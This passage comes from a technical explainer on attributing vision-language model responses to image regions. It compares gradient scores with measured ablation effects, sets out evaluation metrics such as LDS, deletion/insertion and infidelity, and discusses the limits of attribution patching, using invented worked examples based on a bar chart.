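| Bars | 200 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.5 | 7.1 |
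| Axis | 80 | 0.3 | 24 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Title | 40 | 0.2 | 8 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| Blank background | 452 | 0.1 | 45 | 0.1 | 2.1 |

Summing puts the blank background second, ahead of the legend, because its 452 weak scores add up. Taking the mean puts the legend first and the background last, but it also lowers the scores of large regions in which only a part matters, such as a set of bars where the model read only York's. The root of the summed squares lies in between. It is the length of the region's combined gradient, which limits how much the summed target can change when the region's tokens together move a fixed total distance.

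Removing a region changes all its tokens, so the sum of their scores is closest to the ablation effect, provided that the background scores reflect influence and not noise. The mean shows where influence is most concentrated and suits a heat map better. If the regions differ greatly in size, both rankings are worth computing. Using regions of similar size would reduce the problem, though they might then cut across objects.

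In vSTREAM, Kang and colleagues average attention weights over each region before predicting the ablation effect with their formula. Two regions with the same average attention therefore get the same prediction, even if one has 10 tokens and the other has 100. For display, they spread each region's score over its patches in proportion to DINOv3's attention map, which keeps the region's total unchanged.

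Wang and colleagues' totals for the image, the prompt and the earlier output also depend on the number of tokens in each group. They stop generation when the image's share of the total falls below a threshold after the end of a sequence. They had to set this threshold separately for each model, from 2.5% for mPLUG-Owl2 to 25% for InstructBLIP, so shares aren't comparable between models.

The table below compares the methods for a response of $T$ tokens. For methods that average over several inputs, $m$ is the number of steps or noisy copies.

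| Method | Passes for a whole response | Sign | What the scores add up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 1 forward, 1 backward | Never negative | Nothing in particular |
| Gradient times input | 1 forward, 1 backward | Signed | A linear estimate of the change from zero or a reference |
| SmoothGrad | $m$ forward, $m$ backward | Depends on the final step | Nothing in particular |
| Integrated gradients | $m$ forward, $m$ backward | Signed | The change from the reference, more closely as $m$ grows |
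| Attention times gradient (Chefer and colleagues) | 1 forward, 1 backward | Never negative | Nothing in particular |
| GLIMPSE | 1 forward, $T$ backward | Never negative | Nothing in particular |
| AttnLRP | 1 forward, 1 backward | Signed | Approximately the logits, not a change |
| LibraGrad with gradient times input | 1 forward, 1 backward | Signed | Approximately the output value, not a change |
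| DeltaTrace | 2 forward, 1 backward | Signed | Exactly the measured change from the reference |

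## Removing a region and measuring the change

The methods in the table above can give the same region very different scores, and Yuan and colleagues note that no dataset marks which image tokens contributed to a generated reasoning response. Researchers therefore check the scores against the model's own behaviour. They remove part of the image, rescore the same response, and see whether removing high-scoring regions changes the result more than removing others.

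### The ablation effect

Write $I \setminus R_k$ for the image with region $k$ removed. Kang and colleagues define the ablation effect of the region on one response token as the drop in that token's log-probability:

$$\Delta_k(t) = \log p(y_t \mid I, q, y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid I \setminus R_k, q, y_{<t}).$$

The effect on a span is the sum over its tokens. Under teacher forcing, both runs condition each token on the same earlier tokens, so the terms from each run add up to a summed target:

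$$\Delta_k(S) = \sum_{t \in S} \Delta_k(t) = F_S(I) - F_S(I \setminus R_k).$$

The token effects therefore add up exactly to the fall in the span's log-probability.

In the earlier example, where hiding the legend halved the probabilities of "York" and "60", the effect is 0.69 on each of those tokens and 1.39 on the whole reply.

The method of removing a region matters because small effects add up over a long response. If removal lowered every token's log-probability by 0.001 merely because the input looked odd, the total drop over 2,000 tokens would be 2.0, more than the legend's whole effect on the ticket reply.

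### Ways to remove a region

Kang and colleagues block attention to a region's vision tokens by setting the attention scores for those tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their attention weights exactly zero. The tokens keep their places in the sequence, but no token can attend to them.

Blocking can't undo the mixing across patches in the vision encoder, as Liang and colleagues also point out. If the encoder has already copied "orange means 2025" into the bars' tokens, the model can still answer "York" with the legend's tokens blocked. Blocking also redistributes attention. If 30% of a position's attention was on the legend, blocking the legend multiplies that position's other attention weights by 1/0.7, or about 1.43.

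Another option is to replace the tokens with a padding vector. Yuan and colleagues use the embedding of the model's padding token when they estimate how much a response depends on the image and how much on the prompt. This replacement also leaves the information that the encoder spread to neighbouring tokens, and the model can still attend to the replaced positions. In Qwen3-VL, the code would have to remove the region's features that enter at the first three layers as well, or the model would still receive part of the region's information.

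Changing the pixels and running the vision encoder again keeps the removed content from spreading into the tokens for other regions. Yuan and colleagues do this in their main tests, replacing the chosen regions with blurred copies and re-encoding the image at each step. Blurring leaves rough colours and shapes, so a blurred bar chart still shows which orange bar is tallest. A grey box removes those but leaves the outline of whatever it covers.

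| Removal | What can stay behind | What looks unnatural to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Block attention to the tokens | Information the encoder spread to other tokens | A gap in the image, and larger weights on the rest |
| Replace the tokens with padding | The same, plus positions that still attract attention | A vector from the text vocabulary among vision tokens |
| Blur the pixels | Coarse colour, shape and layout | A soft patch in a sharp picture |
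| Grey the pixels | The outline of the region | A blank shape with hard edges |

### Missing evidence or strange input

A fall in log-probability after a removal could mean that the model lost evidence it was using, or that it handles damaged inputs badly. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues made this objection for image classifiers in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019). They proposed replacing the highest-scored pixels in the training and test images, training a new classifier on the altered images so that such inputs are no longer unfamiliar to it, and measuring how much accuracy fell.

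Retraining answers the objection, but it produces a different classifier, which can learn to use evidence that the original ignored, such as a second copy of the same number. Retraining a multimodal model with billions of weights for each attribution method would also take far too much compute, and the response under study would still have come from the old model.

A practical control is to remove a random region of similar size, since both removals produce strange inputs. In Kang and colleagues' tests, averaged over four models, hiding five random regions lowered the log-probability by 0.13, while hiding the five regions that mattered most when removed individually lowered it by 1.02. The strangeness of blocked attention therefore explains little of the larger drop. The control isn't perfect, because the regions that matter most may also be larger or receive more attention, so hiding them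 would disturb the model more.

Removing coherent regions also helps, because hiding a whole legend probably disturbs the model less than hiding the same number of patches scattered over the chart. A method that produces scattered scores may look better in a deletion test because hiding its top-scoring patches does more damage to the picture.

Huang and Chan, who work with text models, separate two effects of a changed input. In their dynamic-routing test, the model recomputes its attention from the perturbed input. In their fixed-routing test, it keeps the attention weights from the original run, so mainly the content of the changed tokens affects the output. Fixed routing keeps the model closer to its original computation but can miss how a region guides attention. If the legend's orange patch directs attention to the orange bars, fixing the weights preserves that guidance after the patch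 is removed, so the test understates the legend's importance.

### One region at a time, random subsets and Shapley values

Suppose the ticket chart prints "60" twice, once above York's orange bar and once beside the orange patch in the legend, as the highest figure for 2025. The model gives the token "60" a probability of 0.60 when at least one copy is visible and 0.06 when both are hidden. Removing either copy alone has an effect of 0, but removing both has an effect of log(0.60/0.06), or 2.30.

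One-at-a-time removal gives both copies a score of zero and suggests that the model never read the number. Shapley values, which come from game theory, average a region's effect over every order in which one could remove the regions. For two regions A and B with separate effects $D_A$ and $D_B$ and a joint effect $D_{AB}$, the values are

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}(D_A + D_{AB} - D_B), \qquad \phi_B = \tfrac{1}{2}(D_B + D_{AB} - D_A).$$

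Each copy of "60" therefore gets 1.15. The two values always add up to the joint effect. Yuan and colleagues use this formula to divide the credit for a response between the image and the prompt.

With 50 regions, exact Shapley values would need about $10^{15}$ subsets, so in practice one has to sample. A simpler scheme removes each region with probability $p$, measures the effect, repeats this many times, and fits one additive score per region. The score approximates the average effect of removing that region when the others are missing at random. In the example, removing one copy matters only if the other is also missing, which happens with probability $p$, so each copy gets a score of $2.30p$.

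| Procedure | Legend copy | Bar copy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one at a time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random subsets, 10% of regions removed | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Random subsets, 50% of regions removed | 1.15 | 1.15 | 2.30 |
| Shapley values | 1.15 | 1.15 | 2.30 |

The last two rows agree only because there are two copies. With three copies, random halves would give each one 0.58, because the other two are both missing a quarter of the time. Shapley values would give each one 0.77.

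Removing one region at a time has the opposite fault when a response needs two regions together. In the earlier example with the legend and the bars, the single effects add up to 2, although hiding both has an effect of only 1. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their ablation effect doesn't average over combinations of regions, because of the computation required, and that their linear formula may miss cases where hiding one region matters only if another is present. However, they do train the formula on random subsets. Their published code removes each region with probability one half, so an image with 50 regions loses about 25 at once.

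Papers often call such measurements "ground truth", as Kang and colleagues do, but the results depend on how the region is removed. If the encoder has copied the legend's meaning into the bars' tokens, blocking the legend's tokens might produce a drop of 0.2, while blurring its pixels might produce a drop of 1.4. Both measurements would be correct, and attribution scores that matched one would not match the other. A high score on a faithfulness test means that a method predicts the effect of one kind of removal well, for one fixed response.

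### LDS and top-K drop

The tests that follow all use the ticket chart, with invented figures. The attribution scores could come from any method.

| Region | Attribution score | Ablation effect when removed alone |
|---|---|---|
| Bars | 10 | 2.1 |
| Axis | 5 | 0.9 |
| Legend | 4 | 1.4 |
| Title | 1 | 0.0 |

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the Spearman rank correlation between predicted and measured ablation effects. A rank correlation compares two orderings and ignores the sizes of the numbers. It is 1 if the orderings match, −1 if one reverses the other, and close to 0 on average if they are unrelated. For $n$ items without ties, with $d_i$ the difference between the two ranks of item $i$, it is

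$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}.$$

Kang and colleagues define LDS across regions. In the table, the axis and the legend swap ranks, so $\sum d_i^2 = 2$ and the LDS is $1 - 12/60 = 0.8$.

The score comes from research on attributing outputs to training data, where researchers compute it over random subsets of that data. They add up the attribution scores of everything in a subset to predict its joint effect, then compare the predictions with the measured effects. For simplicity, the next table uses the six possible pairs of regions as the subsets.

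| Regions removed together | Measured effect | Sum of attribution scores | Sum of single effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title and axis | 0.9 | 6 | 0.9 |
| Title and legend | 1.4 | 5 | 1.4 |
| Legend and axis | 2.0 | 9 | 2.3 |
| Title and bars | 2.1 | 11 | 2.1 |
| Bars and axis | 2.3 | 15 | 3.0 |
| Legend and bars | 2.4 | 14 | 3.5 |

The attribution scores now have an LDS of 0.89, and the single effects, measured directly on the model, have an LDS of 0.94. Adding the single effects predicts that losing the legend and axis is worse than losing the title and bars. The measured effects have the opposite order because the contributions of the legend and axis partly overlap. Measured single effects reach an LDS of 1 only if their sums put the subsets in the right order.

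Top-K drop is the fall in log-probability after removing the $K$ highest-scored regions together. For $K = 1$ the method picks the bars and scores 2.1. For $K = 2$ it picks the bars and axis and scores 2.3, while the best pair, the legend and bars, would score 2.4. The test needs one extra forward pass per image, and it can detect two redundant regions if both are in the top $K$. Kang and colleagues use $K = 5$. Because $K$ counts regions, not area, a method that favours large regions removes more of the image and may score higher for that reason.

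### Deletion and insertion

Deletion and insertion tests follow the whole ranking. They take their common name, RISE, from a 2018 paper by Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, which also introduced an attribution method of that name. In Yuan and colleagues' version, the model's output at each step is the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the fixed response:

$$f(X) = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid X, y_{<t})\Big),$$

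where $X$ is the image and prompt after some removals. This is 0.73 for the ticket reply. Dividing by $n$ stops long responses from producing vanishingly small values.

Yuan and colleagues sort the image tokens by the absolute size of their scores and divide them into at most 20 groups. Deletion blurs the groups in order, starting with the highest. Insertion begins with everything blurred and restores the groups in the same order. Each test therefore takes up to 21 forward passes. With $K$ groups, the deletion curve is

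$$r_k = \min_{j \le k} \frac{f_j - f_K}{f_0 - f_K},$$

where $f_k$ is the output after $k$ groups. The fraction rescales the curve to start at 1 and end at 0, and the minimum stops it from rising again. The insertion curve runs from 0 to 1 and uses a maximum. The score is the area under the curve, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

In the ticket chart, each region can be a group. Suppose that removing the bars, axis and legend together lowers the log-probability by 2.6, and that removing the title never adds to the drop. The "share of score left" is part of a later test.

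| Removed so far | $f$ | Deletion curve | Share of score left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bars | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Bars, axis | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Bars, axis, legend | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Everything | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The method's order gives an area under the deletion curve of 0.19. The best order, which puts the legend before the axis, would score 0.18, and the worst would score 0.57. The mistake barely changes the deletion score because removing the bars already causes most of the drop. It changes the insertion score more, from 0.57 for the best order to 0.52 for the method's. Restoring the bars alone recovers only 0.19 of the range, since the model also needs the legend and the axis.

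Sorting by absolute size is a problem for signed scores. Suppose a method correctly gave the misprinted "70" from the earlier example a large negative score. The deletion test would remove the misprint early and the response would become more probable, but the minimum in the formula would hide the increase, so the method would get no credit for that step.

The rescaling is unreliable when the response hardly depends on the image. The denominator $f_0 - f_K$ is then close to zero, so dividing by it magnifies tiny fluctuations until they fill the whole range. Such responses need a separate check, such as the comparison with a fully blurred image that Xing and colleagues use.

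### Magnitude-aligned scores

RISE depends only on the order of the scores. Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS), which Yuan and colleagues take from Walker and colleagues' 2024 work, also checks their sizes. Let $m_k$ be the share of the total absolute score that belongs to the groups not yet removed. The deletion version adds the mismatch between this share and the response to the curve before taking the area:

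$$\text{MAS}_{\text{del}} = \mathrm{AUC}\big(r_k + |r_k - m_k|\big).$$

The insertion version uses the share restored so far and subtracts the mismatch. Yuan and colleagues clip both curves to the range from 0 to 1.

For the ticket chart, MAS deletion is 0.33, compared with 0.19 for RISE. The method gave the bars half of the total score, but removing them caused 85% of the fall. Squaring all four scores would raise the bars' share to 70% and so improve MAS deletion to 0.23. MAS insertion would stay at 0.37, and the RISE results would not change.

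MAS compares scores with changes in $f$, whereas ablation effects are changes in log-probability. These two kinds of change are nearly proportional when the change per token is small, as in a long response. In a five-token reply they can be far from proportional, so even scores that added up exactly to the fall in log-probability would show some mismatch.

### Controlling how much of the input stays

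Huang and Chan study a different family of tests, which Zhao and Shan developed in 2024 partly in reply to the unnatural-input objection. These tests remove tokens at random, with probabilities that depend on each token's score $s_i$ between 0 and 1, rather than always removing the top-ranked tokens. The sufficiency test, Soft-NS, keeps token $i$'s embedding with probability $s_i$ and sets it to zero otherwise. The comprehensiveness test, Soft-NC, keeps it with probability $1 - s_i$, so it tends to remove high-scored tokens.

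Both tests measure how far the model's next-token distribution moves from $p$ to $p'$, using the Hellinger distance

$$H(p, p') = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2} \Big[\sum_v \big(\sqrt{p_v} - \sqrt{p'_v}\big)^2\Big]^{1/2}.$$

If $H_0$ is the distance when every embedding is zero, then

$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\, H_0 - H_{\text{keep}})}{H_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{H_{\text{remove}}}{H_0}.$$

Suppose the model chooses only between "York" and "Leeds", with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Keeping the tokens with high scores changes these to 0.5 and 0.5, a distance of 0.23 from the original. Zeroing all the tokens changes them to 0.3 and 0.7, a distance of 0.37. Soft-NS is then (0.37 − 0.23)/0.37, or about 0.39.

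Huang and Chan point out that the average score determines how much of the input is kept, so a method with higher scores overall can do well on Soft-NS by keeping more. For example, method A scores the title, legend, bars and axis 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.6, and method B gives the squares of those scores. Both methods rank the regions identically, but A keeps 2.0 regions on average and B keeps 1.34.

Their correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, choosing $\alpha$ for each method so that the average equals a target $\pi$:

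$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi.$$

For $\pi = 0.5$, method A needs $\alpha = 1$ and method B needs $\alpha = 0.5$, so their scores are identical. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0 to 1 and take the area under the resulting curve. A method that does well on sufficiency at small $\pi$ has found a small set of tokens that nearly reproduces the output.

The correction accounts for how much input is kept, but the inputs may still be strange. In Huang and Chan's version of the formula, each random draw either keeps or zeroes a token's whole embedding, so tokens are still removed outright. The Hellinger distance is never negative, so it can't show whether a change made "York" more or less likely, and it covers the whole vocabulary instead of only the response's tokens. Applying these tests to image regions would mean zeroing vision tokens, which would not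 remove any information about the region that the encoder has spread to other tokens.

### Why random scores reach 0.30 and measured removal only 0.72

An LDS of 0 should mean no information and an LDS of 1 a perfect ranking. In Kang and colleagues' comparison, averaged over four models and five kinds of task, random scores get an LDS of 0.30, and scores from removing regions and measuring the change get 0.72. The paper doesn't explain either figure, so the explanations below are inferences.

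Chance can't explain the random baseline's correlation of 0.30. With 50 regions, the correlation between two unrelated orderings has a standard deviation of about 0.14 on one image, so the average over the 1,000 test examples in each category should be within about 0.01 of zero. Region size is a more likely cause. Kang and colleagues add up each baseline's token scores within each region. If "random" means a uniform random number between 0 and 1 for each token, a region of 100 tokens scores about 50 and a region of 10 tokens about 5. The random baseline would then rank regions almost exactly by size, and hiding a large region usually has a larger effect than hiding a small one.

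The figure could also come from measuring LDS on random subsets of different sizes. When all scores are positive, removing more regions raises the predicted effect and usually the measured effect too, so even random positive scores would get an LDS above zero. With 50 regions, each removed with probability one half, the sum of uniform random scores has a correlation of about 0.87 with the number of regions removed.

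Measured removal would score 1 if the test compared each single removal with itself. It most likely scores lower because the reference effects come from random subsets, as they do in the training procedure. When regions are redundant or complementary, their separate effects don't add up to the effect of removing them together, as with the legend and axis in the ticket chart. The removal baseline may also differ from the reference in how it hides a region or in which tokens it scores. Kang and colleagues describe the baseline only as removing visual tokens systematically and measuring the change in output.

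Noise could lower the ceiling further, because a rank correlation counts every region equally, including the many that hardly matter. If $m$ of $n$ regions have effects so close to zero that their order is random, and the rest are in perfect order above them, the expected LDS is

$$1 - \frac{m(m^2 - 1)}{n(n^2 - 1)}.$$

With 50 regions, putting the 33 weakest in random order would lower the rank correlation to 0.71. Repeated runs of the same removal would differ only through rounding, but changing the removal method or span could easily reorder the weak regions.

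Two checks that need little compute would help separate these explanations. Scoring each region by its number of tokens would show whether size alone reaches 0.30. Repeating the removal measurements with the same settings and computing the LDS between the two runs would show how much of the gap between 0.72 and 1 comes from noise.

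## When a gradient predicts the effect of a removal

One gradient of the summed target can replace many separate removals only if its scores are close to the ablation effects we would measure by removing each region. The assumptions behind this approximation are easiest to see if we give each region a gate.

### One gate per region

A gate is a number $a_k$ that sets how much of region $k$ reaches the language model. Let $v_i$ be a vision token in region $R_k$, and let $v_i^0$ be the vector that replaces it after removal. The model then receives

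$$v_i(a_k) = v_i^0 + a_k\,(v_i - v_i^0).$$

The image is intact when every gate is 1, and removing region $k$ moves its gate to 0. The ablation effect is the resulting fall in the summed target:

$$\Delta_k(S) = F_S(1, \dots, 1) - F_S(1, \dots, \underset{k}{0}, \dots, 1).$$

If $F_S$ were a straight line in $a_k$, the fall over a distance of 1 would equal the slope at 1. By the chain rule,

$$\Delta_k(S) \approx \frac{\partial F_S}{\partial a_k}\bigg|_{a=1} = \sum_{i \in R_k} g_i \cdot (v_i - v_i^0).$$

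When removal means replacing a token with zeros, the slope for a region's gate is gradient times input, summed over the region. Since $F_S$ is one number that depends on $K$ gates, one backward pass gives all $K$ slopes.

The argument rests on four premises:

1. The gradient and the removal test use the same summed target and the same signed quantity.
2. $F_S$ is close to a straight line in each gate between 1 and 0.
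3. The gate describes what the removal actually changes.
4. The effects of different regions add up. This matters only for predicting the removal of several regions together, as in top-K drop.

### A different target or a different quantity

Suppose the model writes "Orange marks 2025" before it answers "York", and the legend's gate has a slope of 1.2 for the reasoning and 0.05 for the answer. Even if the model is linear, the gradient of the answer alone predicts that removing the legend has an effect of 0.05, while a removal test on the whole response measures 1.25.

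Even with the right target, a gradient norm can't predict whether a removal will lower or raise the log-probability, because it has no sign. It also doesn't depend on the direction in which removal moves a token. If the gradient is (3, −4) and the token differs from its replacement by (4, 3), the dot product is 12 − 12 = 0, so to first order the removal has no effect, even though the gradient norm is 5.

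### A response that flattens out

Let $F = \min(1, 2a)$, so that half of the region's signal is enough for the full effect. A large, clear axis label might behave like this. At $a = 1$ the slope is 0, but removing the region lowers $F$ by 1. The gradient can also overestimate the effect. For $F = \max(0, 2a - 1)$, the slope at $a = 1$ is 2, but removing the region again lowers $F$ by 1.

Second derivatives don't help in the flat case, since they are also zero there. *HETA* presents them as a remedy for vanishing gradients, with $\log(1 + e^z)$ as its example, but at $z = -10$ that function's first and second derivatives are both about 0.000045. Raising $z$ from $-10$ to 10 increases the function by 10, but the two derivatives together predict an increase of about 0.01. The Taylor formula in the paper is correct only because it evaluates the second derivative at an unknown point between the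 two inputs.

Log-probabilities flatten out as well, and here we can calculate the error exactly. If the logits are linear in the gate, the effect on response token $t$ is

$$\Delta_k(t) = \frac{\partial \log p(y_t)}{\partial a_k} + \mathrm{KL}\big(p_t \,\|\, p_t^{(k)}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p') = \sum_v p_v \log \frac{p_v}{p'_v},$$

where $p_t$ and $p_t^{(k)}$ are the next-token distributions with and without the region. The error comes entirely from the normalising term $\log \sum_v e^{z_v}$, and the gap between that term and its tangent is the KL divergence. In the earlier case where hiding the legend took "York" from 0.99 to 0.5, the slope is 0.05 and the KL divergence is 0.64. Together they give 0.68, the measured fall.

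A KL divergence is never negative, so under this assumption the gradient can only underestimate the effect on each token. The errors then add up over a long response instead of cancelling.

### Responses that the model sampled

How the model chose its tokens also matters. Suppose it gives "York" a probability of 0.8 and "Leeds" 0.2, and hiding the legend makes the two equally likely.

| Token the model writes | How often | Slope | Ablation effect |
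|---|---|---|---|
| York | 80% | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Leeds | 20% | −1.11 | −0.92 |
| Average | | 0.00 | 0.19 |

The average slope is zero for any model and any region. The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, so when a small change in the image raises some of them, it must lower others by the same total. The average ablation effect is the KL divergence, here 0.19. For a sampled response, the signed gradient therefore reflects whether the region made this response more likely relative to others the model might have drawn. It misses the part of the region's effect that doesn't depend on which response the model draws.

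Summed over 100 independent positions like this one, the ablation effect would average 19 and the slope 0, each with a standard deviation of 5.5. If the model always picked the most probable token, the slope would be 28 and the effect 47. Signed first-order scores should therefore work better on responses from greedy decoding than on sampled ones, especially when the responses are long.

This justifies unsigned scores, which the gate argument does not do. For small changes, half the squared slope averages out to the KL divergence. In the table it averages 0.15, fairly close to the KL divergence of 0.19, although the change is large. For a summed target, the products of different tokens' slopes average to zero, just as they do with random signs. So a squared gradient is a noisy estimate of how much the region affects what the model might write.

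### Pixels, tokens and blocked attention

The gradient also has to be taken with respect to whatever the removal changes. Suppose the encoder copies the legend's content into the bars' token, so that $v_L = x_L$ and $v_B = x_L + x_B$, and suppose $F = 0.2\,v_L + 1.2\,v_B$ with $x_L = x_B = 1$. Gradient times input at the pixels gives the legend 1.4, which is the effect of erasing its pixels. At the vision tokens it gives 0.2, which is the effect of deleting the legend's token. Neither score predicts the effect of the other removal, even though the example is linear.

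Kang and colleagues' comparison has this mismatch, since it tests a pixel gradient against blocked attention.

A gradient at the vision tokens doesn't match blocked attention exactly either, because zeroing a token leaves it in the sequence for other positions to attend to. The matching gate multiplies the region's unnormalised attention weights, which we can do by adding $\log a_k$ to its attention scores in every layer and head. If a region receives a share $w$ of one position's attention in one head, the gate changes that share to

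$$w(a) = \frac{a\,w}{a\,w + 1 - w}.$$

The share falls from $w$ to 0 when we block the region, but the slope at $a = 1$ is $w(1 - w)$, so the first-order estimate is only $1 - w$ times the actual fall. The error hardly matters for a share of 0.02. For a share of 0.3, the estimated fall is 0.21, and for a share of 0.95, it is less than 0.05.

### Regions that depend on each other

Even when each slope matches the effect of removing its region alone, the sum of the slopes can differ from the effect of removing several regions together, as can the sum of the single-removal effects. The sum is too large when a response needs two regions together, as in $F = a_1 a_2$, and too small when two regions are redundant, like the two printed copies of "60".

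Attention can hide the influence of redundant regions by itself. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) analyses it as "attention self-repair". If $A_j$ is the attention weight on source $j$ and $G_j$ is the gradient on that weight, the gradient on the attention score is

$$A_j \sum_k A_k\,(G_j - G_k).$$

If a head divides its attention equally between the two copies, and both weights have a gradient of 2, both score gradients are zero. This correctly predicts the effect of blocking one copy, since the softmax moves its share of attention to the other, but not the effect of blocking both.

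### Infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a measure that combines these errors. For a function $f$, an input $x$, scores $\Phi$ and a random change $I$ to the input, infidelity is

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\Phi) = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^\top \Phi - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\big)^2\Big].$$

If $x$ is the list of gates and $I$ marks the removed regions with ones, infidelity is the mean squared error of the predicted ablation effects. Unlike LDS, it checks their size as well as their order. If the scores are the gate slopes, the first-order terms cancel, which leaves

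$$\mathrm{INFD}(\nabla f) = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\tfrac{1}{2} I^\top H I - \dots\big)^2\Big],$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives and the dots stand for higher-order terms. The diagonal entries of $H$ describe how the response bends in one gate, and the others describe how pairs of regions interact.

For $F = a_1 a_2$, with each region removed half the time, the gradient scores of 1 and 1 have an infidelity of 0.25. The best additive scores, 2/3 each, still have an infidelity of 0.08.

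Yeh and colleagues prove that the best scores depend on which changes one tests. The best scores approach the gradient for tiny changes to single features, but they are the measured effects of the removals when one removes one feature at a time. Using the gradient to predict removals is therefore an extrapolation from small changes.

Adding second-order terms can reduce the error. In *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2020), adding them lowered average infidelity on images of handwritten digits from 0.48 to 0.27 for one network and from 0.84 to 0.75 for another. Infidelity also depends on the scale of the scores, which complicates comparisons between methods. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) therefore includes a scaling factor for each method's scores.

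### Attribution patching

Researchers who study the inside of language models face the same trade-off. In activation patching, they replace one internal activation, such as the output of an attention head, with its value on a different prompt, then rerun the model and measure the change. This takes one forward pass per component. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a 1,024-token prompt in the model Chinchilla 70B.

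Nanda's *Attribution Patching* replaces the swaps with a linear estimate of their effects, multiplying the gradient at each activation by the difference between the activation's two values. This is the gate formula with $v_i^0$ taken from the other prompt. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effects for every component.

Nanda found that the gradient approximation is decent for small activations, such as attention head outputs, but bad for large ones, such as the residual stream, the vector that carries everything the model has computed at one position. The approximation is probably bad for image regions too, because removing a vision token removes everything that entered the model at its position.

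The estimates can still be good enough to find the important parts of a model. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy used them to prune the least important connections between components. They report that this outperformed all existing automated methods for identifying the subnetwork that performs a task.

Kramár and colleagues identified two ways in which the method misses important components. One is saturated attention, where the softmax is so flat that its gradient is close to zero. They fix this by recomputing the softmax exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. For a blocked image region, the same idea amounts to dividing each head's contribution at each position by $1 - w$, where $w$ is the share of attention on the region. If the legend's share is 0.95 and the gradient is 2 on that weight and 0 on the others,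 the ordinary estimate is 0.095 and the corrected one is 1.9. The correction requires keeping the attention weights in memory and still treats later layers as linear.

The other failure happens when direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a region's direct effect is 1.00 and its indirect effect is −0.80, but the linear estimate of the indirect effect is −0.98. The true total is 0.20 and the estimate is 0.02. To prevent this, Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the results. This takes one backward pass per layer. By the rule of thumb, that is about as much compute as 57 forward passes in a 28-layer model, which is more than removing 50 regions takes. Averaging absolute values also discards the sign of the effect.

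*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measures the errors on models with 124 million to 9 billion weights. The target is the log-probability of one next token. The table gives the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The second-order columns add a curvature term, either once or in five smaller steps.

| Model and task | Plain gradient | Second order, one step | Second order, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
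|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, choosing a name | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing a name | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | Not run |
| Pythia-410M, choosing a name | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Pythia-410M, recalling a fact | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |

For Pythia-410M on the name task, a single second-order step more than doubled the error because the swap was too large for a local expansion. The 64% error in the last row, from integrated gradients with ten steps along a component's own path, is harder to explain. This method must approach the true effect as the number of steps grows, so either the response along the path is very uneven or the reference measures something slightly different.

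Zhang and Wang also found almost no correlation (0.04) between the error and the curvature of the activation function at the patched component. Most of the curvature comes from the network downstream. Fixing the softmax alone would therefore leave much of the error, although Zhang and Wang tested head outputs and neurons, not the attention scores that Kramár and colleagues corrected.

These percentages don't transfer to a response of thousands of tokens, where the KL terms add up. Text-only work on reasoning gives another reason for caution. In *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) use gradient times activation to estimate how much zeroing a reasoning token's hidden state would lower the log-probability of the answer. They linearise one layer at a time because changing all layers at once may compound the disturbance, and Kang and colleagues'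 blocking acts on all layers at once.

### What extra passes can repair

Integrated gradients handles a flat response by averaging the slope along the path from $a = 0$ to $a = 1$. For $F = \min(1, 2a)$, the slope is 2 for half the path and 0 for the other half, which gives the correct effect of 1. But estimating each region's own effect requires a separate path for each region, with several forward-backward pairs on each, whereas a single forward pass would measure that effect exactly. The same objection applies to the second-order correction, since Zhang and Wang count two backward passes per component for one step.

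The practical version moves all the gates together along one path. Like *DeltaTrace*'s secant slopes, it accounts for flat responses. But its scores divide up the effect of removing the whole image, so they may not match the effect of removing each region alone.

Another option is to evaluate the gradient halfway between the two inputs. In the example where "York" falls from 0.99 to 0.5, the slope at $a = 0.5$ is 0.42, much closer to the true effect of 0.68 than the slope of 0.05 at $a = 1$. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), which studies swaps of a language model's hidden state, shows that on suitably symmetric sets of examples the usual gradient's error is about twice the midpoint's, with the opposite sign. But with many regions, a single midpoint pass must set all the gates to 0.5, so it measures the slopes on an image in which every region is half removed.

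Derivatives at the intact image cannot always predict the effect of removing a region. The functions $\min(1, 2a)$ and the constant 1 have the same value and the same derivatives of every order at $a = 1$, but removing the region ($a = 0$) lowers the first to 0 and leaves the second unchanged.

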